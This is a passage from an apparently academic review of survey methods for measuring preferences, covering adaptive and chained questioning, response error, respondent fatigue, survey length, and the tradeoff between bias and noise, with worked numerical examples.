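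Overlap can also change who finishes a survey. In *Effect of Level Overlap and Color Coding on Attribute Non-Attendance*, 14 per cent of people dropped out without overlap or color coding, 10 per cent with overlap alone and 8 per cent with both. The average number of attributes people considered, out of five, rose from two to three with overlap and to four with both. Overlap may therefore be worth a loss of statistical efficiency that a researcher could make up by recruiting more people, particularly in a large survey. The symposium summary gives similar advice.

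### Adaptive questioning

In adaptive questioning, a computer updates an estimate of the respondent's preferences after each answer, then selects the pair of options expected to be most informative for the next question. It stops after a set number of questions or when the estimate is precise enough.

Suppose a researcher wants to know how many years of waiting a respondent considers equal to one dependent. At the start, she thinks one, two, three, four and five years are equally likely. Each question asks the respondent to choose between a patient with one more dependent and a patient who has waited longer, and she assumes that 10 per cent of answers are mistakes. The true value is four years, but the respondent makes a mistake on the first question. The table shows the probability of each value after each answer.

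| Extra wait in the question | Answer | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any question | | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2.5 years | Longer wait (a slip) | 43% | 43% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1.5 years | More dependents | 8% | 69% | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| 2.5 years | More dependents | 3% | 24% | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| 3.5 years | More dependents | 1% | 5% | 5% | 45% | 45% |
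| 4.5 years | Longer wait | 1% | 8% | 8% | 74% | 8% |

When the error rate is fixed, the most informative question is the one whose answer is hardest to predict, so the researcher always chooses the wait that divides the probabilities most evenly. After the respondent's mistaken answer, the next answer leaves two years as the most probable value. The researcher then asks about 2.5 years again. The new answer contradicts the mistaken one and reverses most of its effect, and she finds the right value after two more questions.

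If she had assumed that people never answer by mistake, she would have ruled out three, four and five years after the first answer. The second answer would have ruled out one year, leaving two as her final estimate. A mistake on the first question would have determined the result, and the two answers would still have looked consistent.

The questions also become harder as the estimate improves. By the end, the researcher asks about waits close to four years, where the respondent is nearly indifferent. The example keeps the error rate at 10 per cent, but a real person would probably make more mistakes at 3.5 years than at 1.5.

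### Allowing for response error

Toubia, Johnson and colleagues, in *Dynamic Experiments for Estimating Preferences*, developed an adaptive method that explicitly allows for mistakes. They used it to measure attitudes to risk and to waiting for money. Their model of risk has three parameters for each person: how much the value of extra money declines as the amounts grow, how far the person distorts probabilities, and how much more heavily losses count than gains. The model of waiting has two, a discount rate and an extra preference for getting money immediately.

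The method starts with a rough guess about these parameters, based on earlier studies and deliberately given little weight. After each answer, the computer finds the most probable values for that respondent. For each pair she hasn't seen, it then calculates how each possible answer would change the remaining uncertainty, and it picks the pair with the greatest expected reduction. It measures this uncertainty with a determinant, much as in a D-efficient design, but recalculates it for each person after every answer.

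A logit model with a noise term gives the probability of each answer, so no single choice can rule out a set of parameter values. After all the respondents finish, the researchers estimate everyone's parameters and the amount of noise together. Data from the whole group then move implausibly extreme individual estimates toward more typical values.

These calculations could have caused delays between questions, so Toubia and colleagues worked out every possible path through the survey beforehand. During the survey, the computer only looks up the next question in a table. With two possible answers per question, the table has 65,535 rows for 16 questions and just over a million for 20.

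The researchers compared their method with price lists, in which a person works through a list of choices that increasingly favour one option. More than 500 people on Mechanical Turk first stated what they would pay for eight gambles, or what amounts would make earlier and later payments equally good. Each person then used one of the methods, which measured their preferences about either risk or waiting. The researchers used the earlier answers to test how well each method predicted them.

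For risk, the adaptive method predicted people's prices significantly better and took about the same time. For waiting, the two methods predicted equally well, but the adaptive method was faster, with 20 questions instead of 75.

The comparison for waiting is the better test of adaptive questioning because the researchers analysed both sets of answers the same way. For risk, they calculated each person's parameters in the price-list group directly from three switching points, without the noise term or the information from other respondents. Some of the adaptive method's advantage may therefore have come from the analysis rather than the questions. The test also used stated buying prices, which were the noisiest and most biased format in the experiment by Hey and colleagues.

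Toubia and colleagues suggest that shorter adaptive surveys might tire people less and so improve the answers themselves, but they did not test this. They also point out that if people are paid according to their answers, a respondent who understood the method could give false answers early on to get more attractive choices later. One solution is to select the question that determines the payment before the survey starts, and to ask it at the end if it hasn't already come up.

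### Does adapting the questions bias the estimates?

Adapting the questions can itself cause bias, because errors in earlier answers affect which questions come later. For example, a mistaken answer that makes dependents look too valuable changes which pairs the respondent sees next. In *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, Hauser and Toubia (2005) studied this bias in a widely used method that selects options of nearly equal estimated value and asks people how strongly they prefer one to the other. The method made less important attributes look too important relative to more important ones. In one set of real data, people's errors were also at least as large as with ordinary orthogonal questions, although marketing researchers had commonly believed that evenly balanced questions would reduce them.

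*Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing* replies that the researcher can ignore the adaptation if she analyses the answers in the right way. The next question depends only on answers already in the data, so the choice of question adds no hidden information about the respondent. In the table above, the final probabilities would be the same if the researcher had fixed those five questions in advance and received the same answers. Bayesian methods, including that of Toubia and colleagues, allow the researcher to ignore the adaptation. But the argument takes the model of the answers as given, so the estimates can still be wrong if people slip more often on nearly balanced questions and the model doesn't allow for it.

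The symposium summary reports simulations by Marcel Jonker in which adapting the questions to each person raised statistical efficiency by about 25 per cent over an efficient design and 40 per cent over a nearly orthogonal one. Adapting only a few questions at the end achieved most of the gain. Adapting late avoids choosing questions based on only the first few answers, which can be misleading, but it also puts the hardest questions where people are most likely to be tired.

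### Chained questions

Chained methods rely on earlier answers even more heavily. An answer in a chained survey becomes part of the next question, whereas in an ordinary adaptive survey the researcher only uses it to decide which question to ask next.

Economists use the tradeoff method to measure how much extra money is worth to someone. A researcher describes an even chance of winning £100 or £20 and asks what amount x would make an even chance of x or £10 equally attractive. Suppose the respondent says £130. The researcher repeats the question, each time replacing £100 with the previous answer, and the respondent says £170, £220 and £280. Each increase makes up for the same loss, getting £10 instead of £20, so each must be worth the same to the respondent, even though the increases grow from £30 to £60. On a scale where £100 is worth 0 and £280 is worth 100, the researcher places £130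 at 25, £170 at 50 and £220 at 75.

Suppose she overshoots on one step, making it worth 1.5 times as much as each of the others. The researcher can't see this and still uses 25, 50 and 75.

| | First amount | Second amount | Third amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's values | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| True values if the first step was too large | 33 | 56 | 78 |
| True values if the last step was too large | 22 | 44 | 67 |

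A slip at the start makes all three values wrong, and so does a slip at the end, because the last amount defines the top of the scale.

The method's inventors expected the errors to be largest for the later amounts. Blavatskyy (2006), in *Error Propagation in the Elicitation of Utility and Probability Weighting Functions*, showed that they are largest in the middle. If a chain has m steps and the errors are independent, the variance of the value assigned to the i-th amount is

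i × (1 − i/m) × σ² / w²

where σ² is the variance of the error in one answer and w is the weight the respondent gives to the probability in the lotteries. In a chain of six steps, the variances of the five amounts in between are in the ratio 5 : 8 : 9 : 8 : 5. The researcher fixes the values of the two end points by definition, and the middle is furthest from both.

A researcher can avoid the chain by asking about each amount separately. For example, she might ask what chance of winning £280 rather than £100 would be as good as £170 for certain. An error in the answer affects only the value of £170. But to interpret the answer, she has to assume that people take probabilities at face value, and many don't. Someone who treats a 50 per cent chance as if it were 40 per cent will give biased answers every time. The tradeoff method avoids this bias because both lotteries use the same probability,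 but it carries an error in one answer into later ones.

Blavatskyy looked for a combination that minimises the total squared error. His procedure first uses a short chain to find a probability that the respondent treats as one half. The researcher then uses this probability to find the amount halfway in value between the two ends of the range, then the halfway point of each half, and so on. This is still a chain, but a much shorter one. Dividing a range into 16 steps takes four rounds of halving, whereas the tradeoff method needs 16 answers in a row.

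The best procedure depends on which questions people answer most noisily. If people made no errors in the tradeoff questions, the long chain would be best. If their answers to the tradeoff questions are at least as noisy as their other answers, halving is best once the number of amounts is large enough. Blavatskyy gives a cautious threshold of 11 to 64 amounts, depending on the probability in the lotteries. His evidence about the noise was indirect, mainly reports that untrained people found the tradeoff questions hardest to understand. No study had yet measured the errors in all three types of question.

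The symposium summary describes PAPRIKA, a method that keeps questions easy by having people compare options that usually differ on only two attributes. If someone prefers A to B and B to C, the software infers that she prefers A to C instead of asking, which reduces the number of questions. But the software can also infer preferences about other pairs from a wrong answer, and because she never sees those pairs, she has no opportunity to contradict it.

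### When earlier answers are a poor guide

Even a method that allows for random slips can go wrong if the respondent changes her mind or decides in a way the model doesn't describe. Keswani and colleagues tested this with 50 simulated respondents per setting, most of whom gave each attribute a random weight. Each respondent made between 5 and 50 pairwise comparisons. The researchers then checked how often the estimated weights predicted each respondent's choices in 1,000 new pairs.

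They compared randomly selected pairs with two adaptive methods, which computer scientists call active learning. One chose the pair that was closest to a tie under the current estimate. The other, a Bayesian method, tracked many possible sets of weights and chose a pair whose options those sets ranked differently. The adaptive methods were more accurate when the respondent's preferences were stable and fitted the model. The table shows the results when preferences were unstable or did not fit the model.

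| Simulated respondent | Adaptive compared with random questions |
|---|---|
| Random noise after valuing both options | Bayesian method better, even with a lot of noise |
| Weights change once, five attributes | Bayesian method usually recovers and moves ahead |
| Weights change after 20 or 30 answers, ten attributes | Often no better, sometimes worse |
| Weights vary randomly at every question | Almost no advantage, unless the variation is very small |
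| Decisions follow a short decision tree | Slightly better with many attributes, otherwise no better or worse |
| A few attributes affect each other's weight | Better after 30 questions |
| Many attributes missing from the model | Little advantage |

Some respondents changed from weighing every attribute to considering only one, and others did the reverse. In the most drastic change, respondents switched to an unrelated set of weights. Even after this change, the Bayesian method overtook random questions within about 20 answers when there were five attributes, but with ten attributes neither adaptive method did better than random questions in the answers that followed.

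Changes in preferences harm an adaptive method in two ways. Like any method, it includes the old answers in its estimate, but it also uses them to select new questions. If a respondent has switched from considering dependents to considering waiting time, the computer will continue for some time to ask questions designed to refine her old weights. Random questions are less informative when preferences are stable, but they don't depend on her earlier answers.

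It is less obvious why the Bayesian method's advantage depended on the kind of random variation. The method kept its advantage when the noise arose after the respondent had valued both patients, and such noise can be equally large for every pair. If the weights themselves vary, the noise grows with the differences between the patients. It would be three times as large for three dependents against six years of waiting as for one dependent against two years, so its variance would be nine times as large. This exactly cancels the ninefold gain in information calculated earlier, and may help explain why choosing questions carefully achieved so little in the simulations where the weights varied.

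A wrong model causes a similar difficulty, because the computer uses the model to judge which questions are informative. For someone who cares only whether a patient is over 50, the most useful questions compare patients just above and below that age. If the model assumes that each year of age has the same weight, the computer won't identify those questions as especially informative.

These results come entirely from simulated respondents, who never got tired or looked only at the top line, and whose answers did not get noisier when a question was long or upsetting. The simulations therefore leave out much of the elicitation error that informative questions can cause, and may be too favourable to adaptive methods. Keswani and colleagues call for experiments in which people answer both random and adaptively chosen comparisons, and suggest that a carefully selected fixed set of questions would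 be a harder benchmark than random ones.

They also point out that a researcher can correct for many of these problems if she expects them. If first answers are likely to be unsettled, she can discard them or give recent answers more weight. If she suspects that age affects the weight on dependents, she can include that possibility in the model from the start. Both remedies increase estimation error when preferences turn out to be stable and simple, because the first leaves fewer usable answers and the second adds weights to estimate.

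## How many questions to ask each person

Asking each person more questions can make up for this lost precision, but respondents may be tired by the time they reach the extra questions, or they may have found a quick way of answering that they wouldn't use anywhere else.

Most researchers ask each person about a dozen questions. *Stated Choice Methods in Long-Acting and Extended-Release HIV Technologies*, a 2026 review, found a median of 12 and a range from 6 to 24. Of the 18 surveys covered by *Patient, Physician, and Caregiver Preferences for Lung Cancer Treatment* (2026), 13 asked each person between 10 and 14.

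### When bias grows with every question

Suppose a researcher estimates a preference by averaging one person's answers. The noise in a single answer has a variance of 1, and the bias in the average grows by 0.02 with each question. The mean squared error after n questions, bias squared plus variance divided by n, is then

mean squared error = (0.02n)² + 1/n

| Questions | Bias squared | Noise | Mean squared error |
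|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 11 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 30 | 0.36 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

The error is lowest near 11 questions. Asking 20 is no better than asking 5, and asking 30 is much worse. The researcher can see only the noise column, which keeps falling as she adds questions to the survey, so a longer one will always look better to her.

If the bias grows by b per question and the noise variance is σ², the best number of questions is the cube root of σ²/(2b²). Because of the cube root, the answer isn't very sensitive to b or σ². Halving b only raises the best number from 11 to 17. In the original example, anything from 8 to 14 questions gives an error within 10 per cent of the minimum.

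Whether the bias keeps growing matters more. If it stopped growing at 0.2 after ten questions, the error would be 0.13 with 11 questions and 0.07 with 30, so the longer survey would be better.

### How people adapt to a task

Li, Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues (2022), in *The More You Ask, the Less You Get*, looked for a growing bias of this kind. They attribute it to adaptation, in which people who answer many similar questions develop a way of deciding that suits the task but may not resemble how they decide elsewhere. In one earlier experiment, people made 144 choices between $20 now and a larger sum later. Since the $20 never changed, a respondent could learn to ignore it and divide the later sum by the length of the wait. This is quick and gives consistent answers, but few financial decisions outside the laboratory offer the same immediate sum every time.

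Li and colleagues had four hypotheses. The first three were that people change how they decide as they answer more questions, that this change depends on the format of the task, and that it affects their choices and so the preferences a researcher estimates from them. The fourth was that external validity, the ability to predict behaviour in other settings, can improve up to some number of questions and then get worse if people decide differently in those settings.

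The researchers had 300 people on Mechanical Turk make 32 choices each between a smaller sum sooner and a larger sum later. To see how people were deciding, they hid the amounts and delays in boxes that respondents had to open with the mouse. On average, people opened 8.9 boxes on the first question and 4.9 on the last. They also increasingly compared the options on a single attribute, such as amount against amount, instead of looking at one option's amount and delay together.

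Some people saw the delays in days and others saw the same delays in hours. In the first half of the task, comparisons of amounts increased more in the days group, and comparisons of delays increased more in the hours group. These differences were small and the confidence intervals for the trends overlap, so this is fairly weak evidence that adaptation depends on the format.

The link to choices was clearer. People who increasingly compared amounts tended to become more patient, with a correlation of 0.31. Those who increasingly compared delays became slightly less patient, but this could have been chance. On average, patience did not change significantly during the task.

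### Whether longer surveys predict behaviour less well

To test external validity, Li and colleagues used Toubia and colleagues' 20-question adaptive survey about waiting for money. They estimated each person's preferences from the first answer alone, then from the first two, and so on up to 20. In one group of 1,308 people, they checked how well each estimate predicted 12 separate choices about money and self-reported behaviours such as smoking, flossing and repaying credit cards. In another group, they did the same for the credit scores of 417 people.

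They also reanalysed the eye movements of 70 people who had made 20 choices, each between four laptops with six attributes. Here they predicted one further choice, between six laptops, that people made either before or after the other 20.

| Preference measured | What the researchers predicted | Best number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rate | Other choices about money | Peak at 9 |
| Extra preference for immediate money | Other choices about money | Peak at 7 |
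| Discount rate | Self-reported behaviour | No clear gain after 6 |
| Extra preference for immediate money | Self-reported behaviour | No significant pattern |
| Discount rate | Credit score | No clear gain after 7 |
| Extra preference for immediate money | Credit score | No clear gain after 10 |
| Laptop features | Choice between six laptops, made afterwards | Peak at 6 |
| Laptop features | Choice between six laptops, made beforehand | Peak at 3 |

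Predictions got significantly worse only when the researchers were predicting another choice in the same study. The later questions neither improved nor clearly worsened predictions of credit scores and everyday behaviour. Li and colleagues point out that many things besides patience affect those outcomes, which makes a small decline hard to detect. The results still suggest that at least half of the 20 questions were unnecessary for predicting credit scores.

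The peaks in the adaptive survey could also arise because adaptive questions get harder as the survey goes on. The laptop study avoids this problem because its questions were fixed in advance. People looked at 77 per cent of the information on the first question and 61 per cent on the last, and they concentrated on fewer attributes. When the choice among six laptops came after the questions, estimates based on the first six answers gave the laptop each person chose an average probability of 69 per cent. Adding later answers lowered that probability. However, the study had only 70 people, and they all got the same questions in the same order, so the drop after the sixth question could partly reflect the particular laptops that came next.

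### Adaptation and fatigue

Adaptation and fatigue can look alike, because bored respondents and respondents who have found an efficient method both speed up and read less. But fatigue makes answers less consistent, whereas following a settled rule need not. Li and colleagues could check consistency in the mouse-tracking study because the last 16 questions were nearly identical to the first 16, and they found that people did not contradict themselves more on later questions.

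Greater efficiency can also be good. *Learning affects top down and bottom up modulation of eye movements* describes robust findings that people get faster, use less information and become more accurate as they make a series of decisions. When measuring preferences, though, a researcher can usually check only whether answers are consistent, not whether they are accurate.

In *How Many Questions Should You Ask in Choice-Based Conjoint Studies?*, Johnson and Orme (1996) found that people's answers changed over the course of a survey, even though they remained consistent. They used 21 data sets from customers of Sawtooth Software, where they worked, with 8 to 20 questions per person. Because each person got different, randomly generated questions, they could estimate weights separately from everyone's first answer, everyone's second answer and so on. Later answers were slightly more reliable,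 and by the end of the longest surveys people took only about 12 seconds per question, a third of the time they spent on the first.

But the weights on brand and price shifted during the survey. In the seven data sets suitable for a question-by-question comparison, brand was nearly twice as important as price on the first question and about equally important on the tenth. Across 18 data sets, brand's importance relative to price fell by about 20 per cent between the first and second halves of the survey. The shift was smaller when people had already done a similar exercise, as we would expect if it came from people getting used to the task.

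Johnson and Orme could not say which weights were right. They thought early answers might better represent impulse purchases, and later answers carefully considered ones. Li and colleagues similarly suggest that adaptation could improve predictions of decisions people make repeatedly, such as which groceries to buy.

### Evidence that long surveys do little harm

In 2015, political scientists ran six experiments in which more than 6,500 Americans each chose between two hypothetical presidential candidates 30 times. Every candidate had a level of education, a party, and 2 to 18 other attributes. If people had stopped paying attention, education and party should have had less and less effect on their choices. The table shows how much each changed the probability of choosing a candidate in the five experiments on Mechanical Turk.

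| Question | Effect of education | Effect of party |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 points | 26 points |
| 2 | 15 points | 24 points |
| 30 | 14 points | 23 points |

Most of the decline came right after the first question. If random lapses caused the small drop between questions 2 and 30, people were answering at most about an extra 8 per cent of the questions at random by the end. The sixth experiment, with people from a commercial survey panel, gave similar results.

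Transport researchers had worried about fatigue since 1994, when Bradley and Daly found that answers became noisier during a survey of up to 16 choices. *Not bored yet* (Hess, Hensher and Daly, 2012) re-examined fatigue using five surveys from Britain, Denmark, Australia and the United States. Each person answered between 8 and 16 questions in random order, so a difference between early and late answers could not come from the questions themselves.

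The noise didn't increase consistently in any of the surveys, and sometimes it fell. In one sample from Atlanta, people were 23 per cent more consistent on the eighth question than on the first. Allowing the noise to vary barely changed the estimates of what people would pay. In the same sample, the estimated value of an hour of travel time was $8.12 with constant noise and $8.09 with varying noise.

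The only sharp drop in consistency was among Danish non-commuters, between the first question and the second. Hess and colleagues traced it to a strong tendency to pick the left-hand option on the first question. Because many people did this, their first answers were easy to predict, so they looked unusually careful in a model that measured only consistency.

Hess and colleagues think the design of the 1994 survey may explain its different result. It asked people to compare pairs from a set of nine options until their answers gave a full ranking, so people may have seen the same options repeatedly and become bored. However, *Discrete choice experiments*, a 2025 primer for communication researchers, cites some evidence that noise and drop-out increase as a survey approaches or exceeds 20 questions.

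### Why the results differ

These findings are largely compatible, because the researchers measured different things. The candidate experiments and the transport surveys tested whether people kept answering in a similar way, while Li and colleagues tested whether the answers predicted a different choice. Someone who applies the same simple rule to every question can answer consistently and still choose differently elsewhere.

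Averages can also hide changes in individuals. Suppose everyone in the kidney survey begins by treating one dependent as equal to two years of waiting. Over the survey, half of them shift to treating one dependent as equal to three years, and the other half to treating one dependent as equal to one year. The average is still two years, but every individual estimate is off by a year. Something similar may have happened in the mouse-tracking study, where individuals' patience changed along with their attention but average patience did not.

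The difficulty of each question probably matters as well. In *From simple to complex* (Vossler and Zawojska, 2025), participants made choices about publicly provided goods with real money at stake. Estimates of willingness to pay were the same whether participants answered a single question with two options or a series of them. Estimates were lower when participants answered a series of questions with three options, partly because people more often stuck with the status quo.

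Complexity can't be the whole explanation, because some people in the candidate experiments compared 20 attributes at a time and the results still held up. *Using eye tracking to understand decision making in conjoint experiments* suggests why. As the number of attributes grew, people concentrated on the important ones and ignored the others, and their choices remained fairly stable. Ignoring an attribute does little harm unless it would have changed the choice, which is more likely when people choose between four similar laptops than between a Democrat and a Republican.

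### Asking more people instead

A researcher who wants a group's average preference can avoid much of this problem by asking more people fewer questions. *Using stated preference methods to design gender-affirming long-acting PrEP programs* divided its 40 survey questions about HIV prevention into four versions of ten and randomly assigned each person one version.

Suppose a researcher can collect 1,200 answers in total. The bias and noise are the same as in the first example, and true preferences have a variance of 1 across people. The table gives the mean squared error for the group's average preference and for one person's preference.

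| People | Questions each | Error in the group average | Error for one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 120 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 400 | 3 | 0.007 | 0.34 |
| 1,200 | 1 | 0.002 | 1.00 |

Asking each person one question is best for estimating the group average but worst for learning about individuals, because the researcher would do about as well by assuming that everyone has the average preference. A hospital that wants its organ-allocation policy to reflect public opinion could use the design in the last row, but a doctor helping one patient choose a treatment needs something closer to the second row.

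Recruiting people also costs money. If finding a respondent costs c and each answer costs q, the most precise group average for a given budget, leaving bias aside, comes from asking each person

√((c/q) × (σ²/τ²))

questions, where σ² is the noise variance of one answer and τ² is the variance of true preferences between people. A choice between two nearly equal options has a noise variance of about 4 on the log-odds scale. If preferences vary by 1 on that scale, and finding a person costs as much as 20 answers, the best number is about nine. A bias that grows with each question would lower it.

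Johnson and Orme's data give some idea of how extra questions compare with extra people. They split each sample in half at random, estimated the weights in each half, and measured the error as 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the two sets of weights. Doubling the number of questions reduced this error by about 30 per cent. They concluded that doubling the number of people would help about as much, since precision improves with the square root of the sample size. But 1 − r² behaves like a variance, so doubling the number of people should cut it by close to half. On that calculation, doubling the questions helped only about as much as recruiting 40 per cent more people. A bias that everyone shares would also not show up in this comparison, because both halves answered equally long surveys.

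When each person's own preference matters, a researcher can make up for short surveys by combining each person's answers with the group average. With three answers per person in the example above, the best weighting is three-quarters on the person's own answers and one-quarter on the group average. This lowers the typical person's error from 0.34 to 0.25. But for someone whose preference is two standard deviations from the average, it raises the error to about 0.44, because it moves the estimate towards a group they don't resemble. Asking too few questions therefore hurts people with unusual preferences the most.

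A longer survey would be more useful if the researcher could slow down respondents' adaptation. Li and colleagues suggest occasionally changing the question format, or adding breaks and unrelated questions, though they did not test these ideas. They are unsure whether higher pay would help, since a motivated respondent might work harder to find a shortcut. They also recommend re-estimating the preferences from the first few answers, then from progressively more, and discarding the later answers if the estimates start to predict behaviour outside the survey less accurately.

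## Finding out which error is larger

Discarding a respondent's later answers improves an estimate only if it removes more bias than it adds noise. A researcher faces the same comparison when she chooses between long and short surveys, hard and easy questions, or ratings and choices. We know from statistics how quickly random error shrinks as answers accumulate. But a researcher has to observe people to learn how noisy or biased they are under a particular procedure.

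### Why theory isn't enough

*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014), an earlier paper on the crowd-work experiments, proves upper and lower limits on the error of the best possible method for pairwise comparisons. But even in the most favourable case, the upper limit is 400,000 times the lower one. A researcher who knows the noise scale can calculate the likely error much more precisely, but she can't get the noise scale from theory.

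They advise first trying each format on a few questions whose answers the researcher knows. That works for distances between cities, but nobody knows the correct answer to how much a kidney patient's dependents should count. The 2014 paper reports that workers disagreed 29 per cent of the time when comparing advertising taglines and 31 per cent when scoring them. Shah and colleagues later reported 44 and 42 per cent, which reverses the order. The median times in the two reports match exactly, so both sets of figures probably come from the same answers.

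Noise also varies with the topic, the format and the population. In the eight political science surveys that King and his co-authors repeated, the share of people who gave the same answer twice ranged from 73 per cent, which implies that about 16 per cent of answers were wrong, to 81 per cent, which implies about 11 per cent. In another survey, the people they asked again after about a week repeated 80 per cent of their choices between candidates, but 87 to 97 per cent of their answers to ordinary questions about the same issues.

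Younger, non-white and male respondents were often less consistent than others, and such gaps can make groups with the same preferences appear to differ. Suppose 80 per cent of men and 80 per cent of women prefer patient A, but men answer 20 per cent of questions wrongly and women 10 per cent. The survey will show 68 per cent support among men and 74 per cent among women. In one of the eight surveys, men and women seemed to differ by 4 percentage points in how they judged immigrants who had previously entered the country without authorisation. Correcting for each group's errors reduced the difference to half a point, which could have been due to chance.

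Keswani and colleagues similarly conclude that a researcher should assess how much preferences and answers are likely to vary in a setting before using adaptive questions there.

### When the better procedure changes

Suppose that answers under procedure A are 0.3 too high on average and have a noise variance of 1. Procedure B has no bias, but people find its questions harder, so the noise variance is 4. After n answers, the mean squared errors are

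A: 0.3² + 1/n

B: 4/n

| Answers | Error with A | Error with B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 33 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.004 |

A is more accurate with up to 33 answers and B with 34 or more. In general, the two are equally accurate when

n = (noise variance of B − noise variance of A) / bias²

A is clearly better for a doctor who wants to know one patient's preferences from a dozen questions, but B is far better for a survey in which 500 people answer a dozen questions each. The typical error in the survey's group average would be 0.3 with A and less than 0.03 with B, leaving aside real differences between people, which affect both procedures equally.

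This assumes that A biases everyone in the same direction. If A instead makes answers 0.3 too high for half the people and 0.3 too low for the other half, the biases nearly cancel in the group average. A would then be better for the large survey too, although each person's estimate would be as biased as before. The researcher therefore needs to know both the average bias and how the bias varies between people.

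The threshold is very sensitive to the size of A's bias. Halving the bias raises the threshold from 33 answers to 133, and doubling the bias lowers it to 8. Yet the bias is usually what researchers know least about. Measuring it with a standard error of 0.1 would take 500 answers under each procedure, and the researcher would already have to know that B has no bias. No single respondent could give that many answers, so she would have to measure the bias in a larger group and assume that it applies to each person.

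Researchers have several ways to look for noise and bias, and each of them misses something.

| Test | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a question | Random error in the answers | Errors the respondent makes both times |
| Using two formats | Bias in at least one of them | Bias that both formats share |
| Varying the order or length | Bias that changes during the survey | Bias present from the first question |
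| Attention checks | Frequent lapses | Occasional lapses, simplifying rules, misreadings |
| Estimating the noise scale | How closely the answers follow the model | Stable bias; whether the people or the model cause the noise |
| Predicting later behaviour | Errors that matter outside the survey | Shared bias, if the researcher only checks who does more or less of something |

### Repeating a question

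King and his co-authors asked five questions and then repeated the first with the two options swapped. Nobody in their surveys reported noticing a repeated question, so memory probably did little to make the answers agree.

Disagreement between two answers isn't the same as the rate of slips. If one option is clearly right for the respondent, her two answers disagree when exactly one of them is a slip. With an independent slip rate of 10 per cent, the probability of this is

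0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18 per cent

This matters when we compare studies. In the kidney study, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), people departed from their usual answer 10 to 18 per cent of the time on certain pairs. In the eight political surveys, people contradicted themselves 23 per cent of the time, which implies a slip rate of 13 per cent, within the range for the kidney study.

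Response stability, the share of times a person gives their most frequent answer to a repeated question, can make people look more reliable than they are. The researcher identifies the most frequent answer from the same few repetitions, so a mistake made often enough counts as the person's usual answer. Someone who answers by tossing a coin has an average stability of 75 per cent over three repetitions and 62 per cent over ten.

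A researcher can sometimes estimate consistency even if she forgot to repeat a question. King and his co-authors measured how the share of people making the same choice in two questions changed as the questions differed on fewer attributes, then extended the trend to questions with no differences. In one survey with seven attributes, every pair of questions differed on at least three, so they had to extend the trend a long way. In that survey and the other seven, the estimate was still close to the figure from a repeated question.

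### Near-ties and wrong models

In a random utility model, someone who is indifferent between two patients will contradict herself half the time, so a change of answer isn't always an extra error. A researcher has to compare the observed disagreement with what the model predicts for that pair. The last column of the table shows what would happen if the respondent also answered a fifth of the questions without reading them.

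| Chance of choosing the preferred option | Disagreement the model predicts | Disagreement with lapses added |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 48% | 49% |
| 80% | 32% | 38% |
| 95% | 10% | 24% |

The lapses barely raise the disagreement on close pairs, but they more than double it on the easiest pair. About 50 repetitions of easy pairs, spread over many respondents, would be enough to detect the lapses. With pairs that people decide 60 to 40, the researcher would need nearly 20,000 repetitions.

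People may also change their repeated answers less often than the model predicts. Suppose a model of the kidney choices predicts that they will change 30 per cent of these answers, but they change only 12 per cent. The model may leave out something people care about. Its effect on their choices would then be counted as noise, even though they would make the same choice when they saw the same pair again. In that case most of the apparent noise would come from the model, and the researcher should improve it before blaming the respondents. This comparison requires separate weights for each person, because a model with one set of weights for everyone also counts real differences between people as noise.

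King and his co-authors found that consistency hardly depended on how different the options were, which seems to conflict with the random utility model. In one of their tests, people chose between media articles in 48 combinations of source and headline. The consistency of each combination in one sample had a correlation of only 0.23 with its consistency in another, which could have been due to chance. However, each combination had only about 50 respondents in one sample and 100 in the other, so chance alone would typically have moved its consistency by 4 to 6 percentage points. Two headlines can also be nearly tied on average while every reader has a clear favourite. A better test would check whether each person changes their answer more often on pairs they value almost equally.

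### Errors that repeat

Repeating a question reveals only errors that change from one occasion to the next, so it doesn't detect consistent misreadings or simplifying rules such as always choosing the patient with more dependents. For example, a respondent who thinks "years waiting" means how long the patient can still safely wait will favour the patient with the lower number every time.

*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem in the human ratings that developers use to train AI systems. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another may take it to mean emotionally supportive, and a third may take it to mean offering practical steps. Each can apply their reading consistently, so repeating the questions won't reveal that their readings differ. A researcher who sees only the disagreement may conclude that the raters have different values, when the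 instructions were unclear.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest finding such misreadings by interviewing people about how they understood the criteria, or by checking statistically whether different groups interpret the same question differently. King and his co-authors recommend looking for misreadings before the survey starts, by giving a few people a draft and asking what they took each question to mean.

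Changing the wording can expose another kind of error. If someone gives different answers to two questions that mean the same thing, they may be forming a view on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a random utility model doesn't distinguish a weak preference from having no opinion or reacting to the wording. Someone who chooses A 75 per cent of the time may weakly prefer A, but if they choose it only under one wording, the researcher has measured the effect of the wording.

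### Comparing formats, orders and lengths

Asking the question in a second format can reveal a bias that repeating the first format would miss. Suppose people value a concert ticket at $40 on average when they name a price and at $46 when they choose whether to buy at various prices, and each average has a standard error of $1. The $6 gap is too large to be chance, so at least one format must be off by $3 or more. Recruiting more people would not help, because the bias is already larger than the random error.

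The researcher still can't tell which format is wrong. Hey and colleagues could estimate the bias in prices only because they assumed that choices had none. Adding a third format doesn't remove the need for such an assumption, because a bias common to all three leaves the gaps between them unchanged. Agreement between formats is also weaker evidence of accuracy if people use the same shortcut in each. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) reports that different methods of measuring attitudes to risk give inconsistent results, and that hypothetical choices don't predict actual ones.

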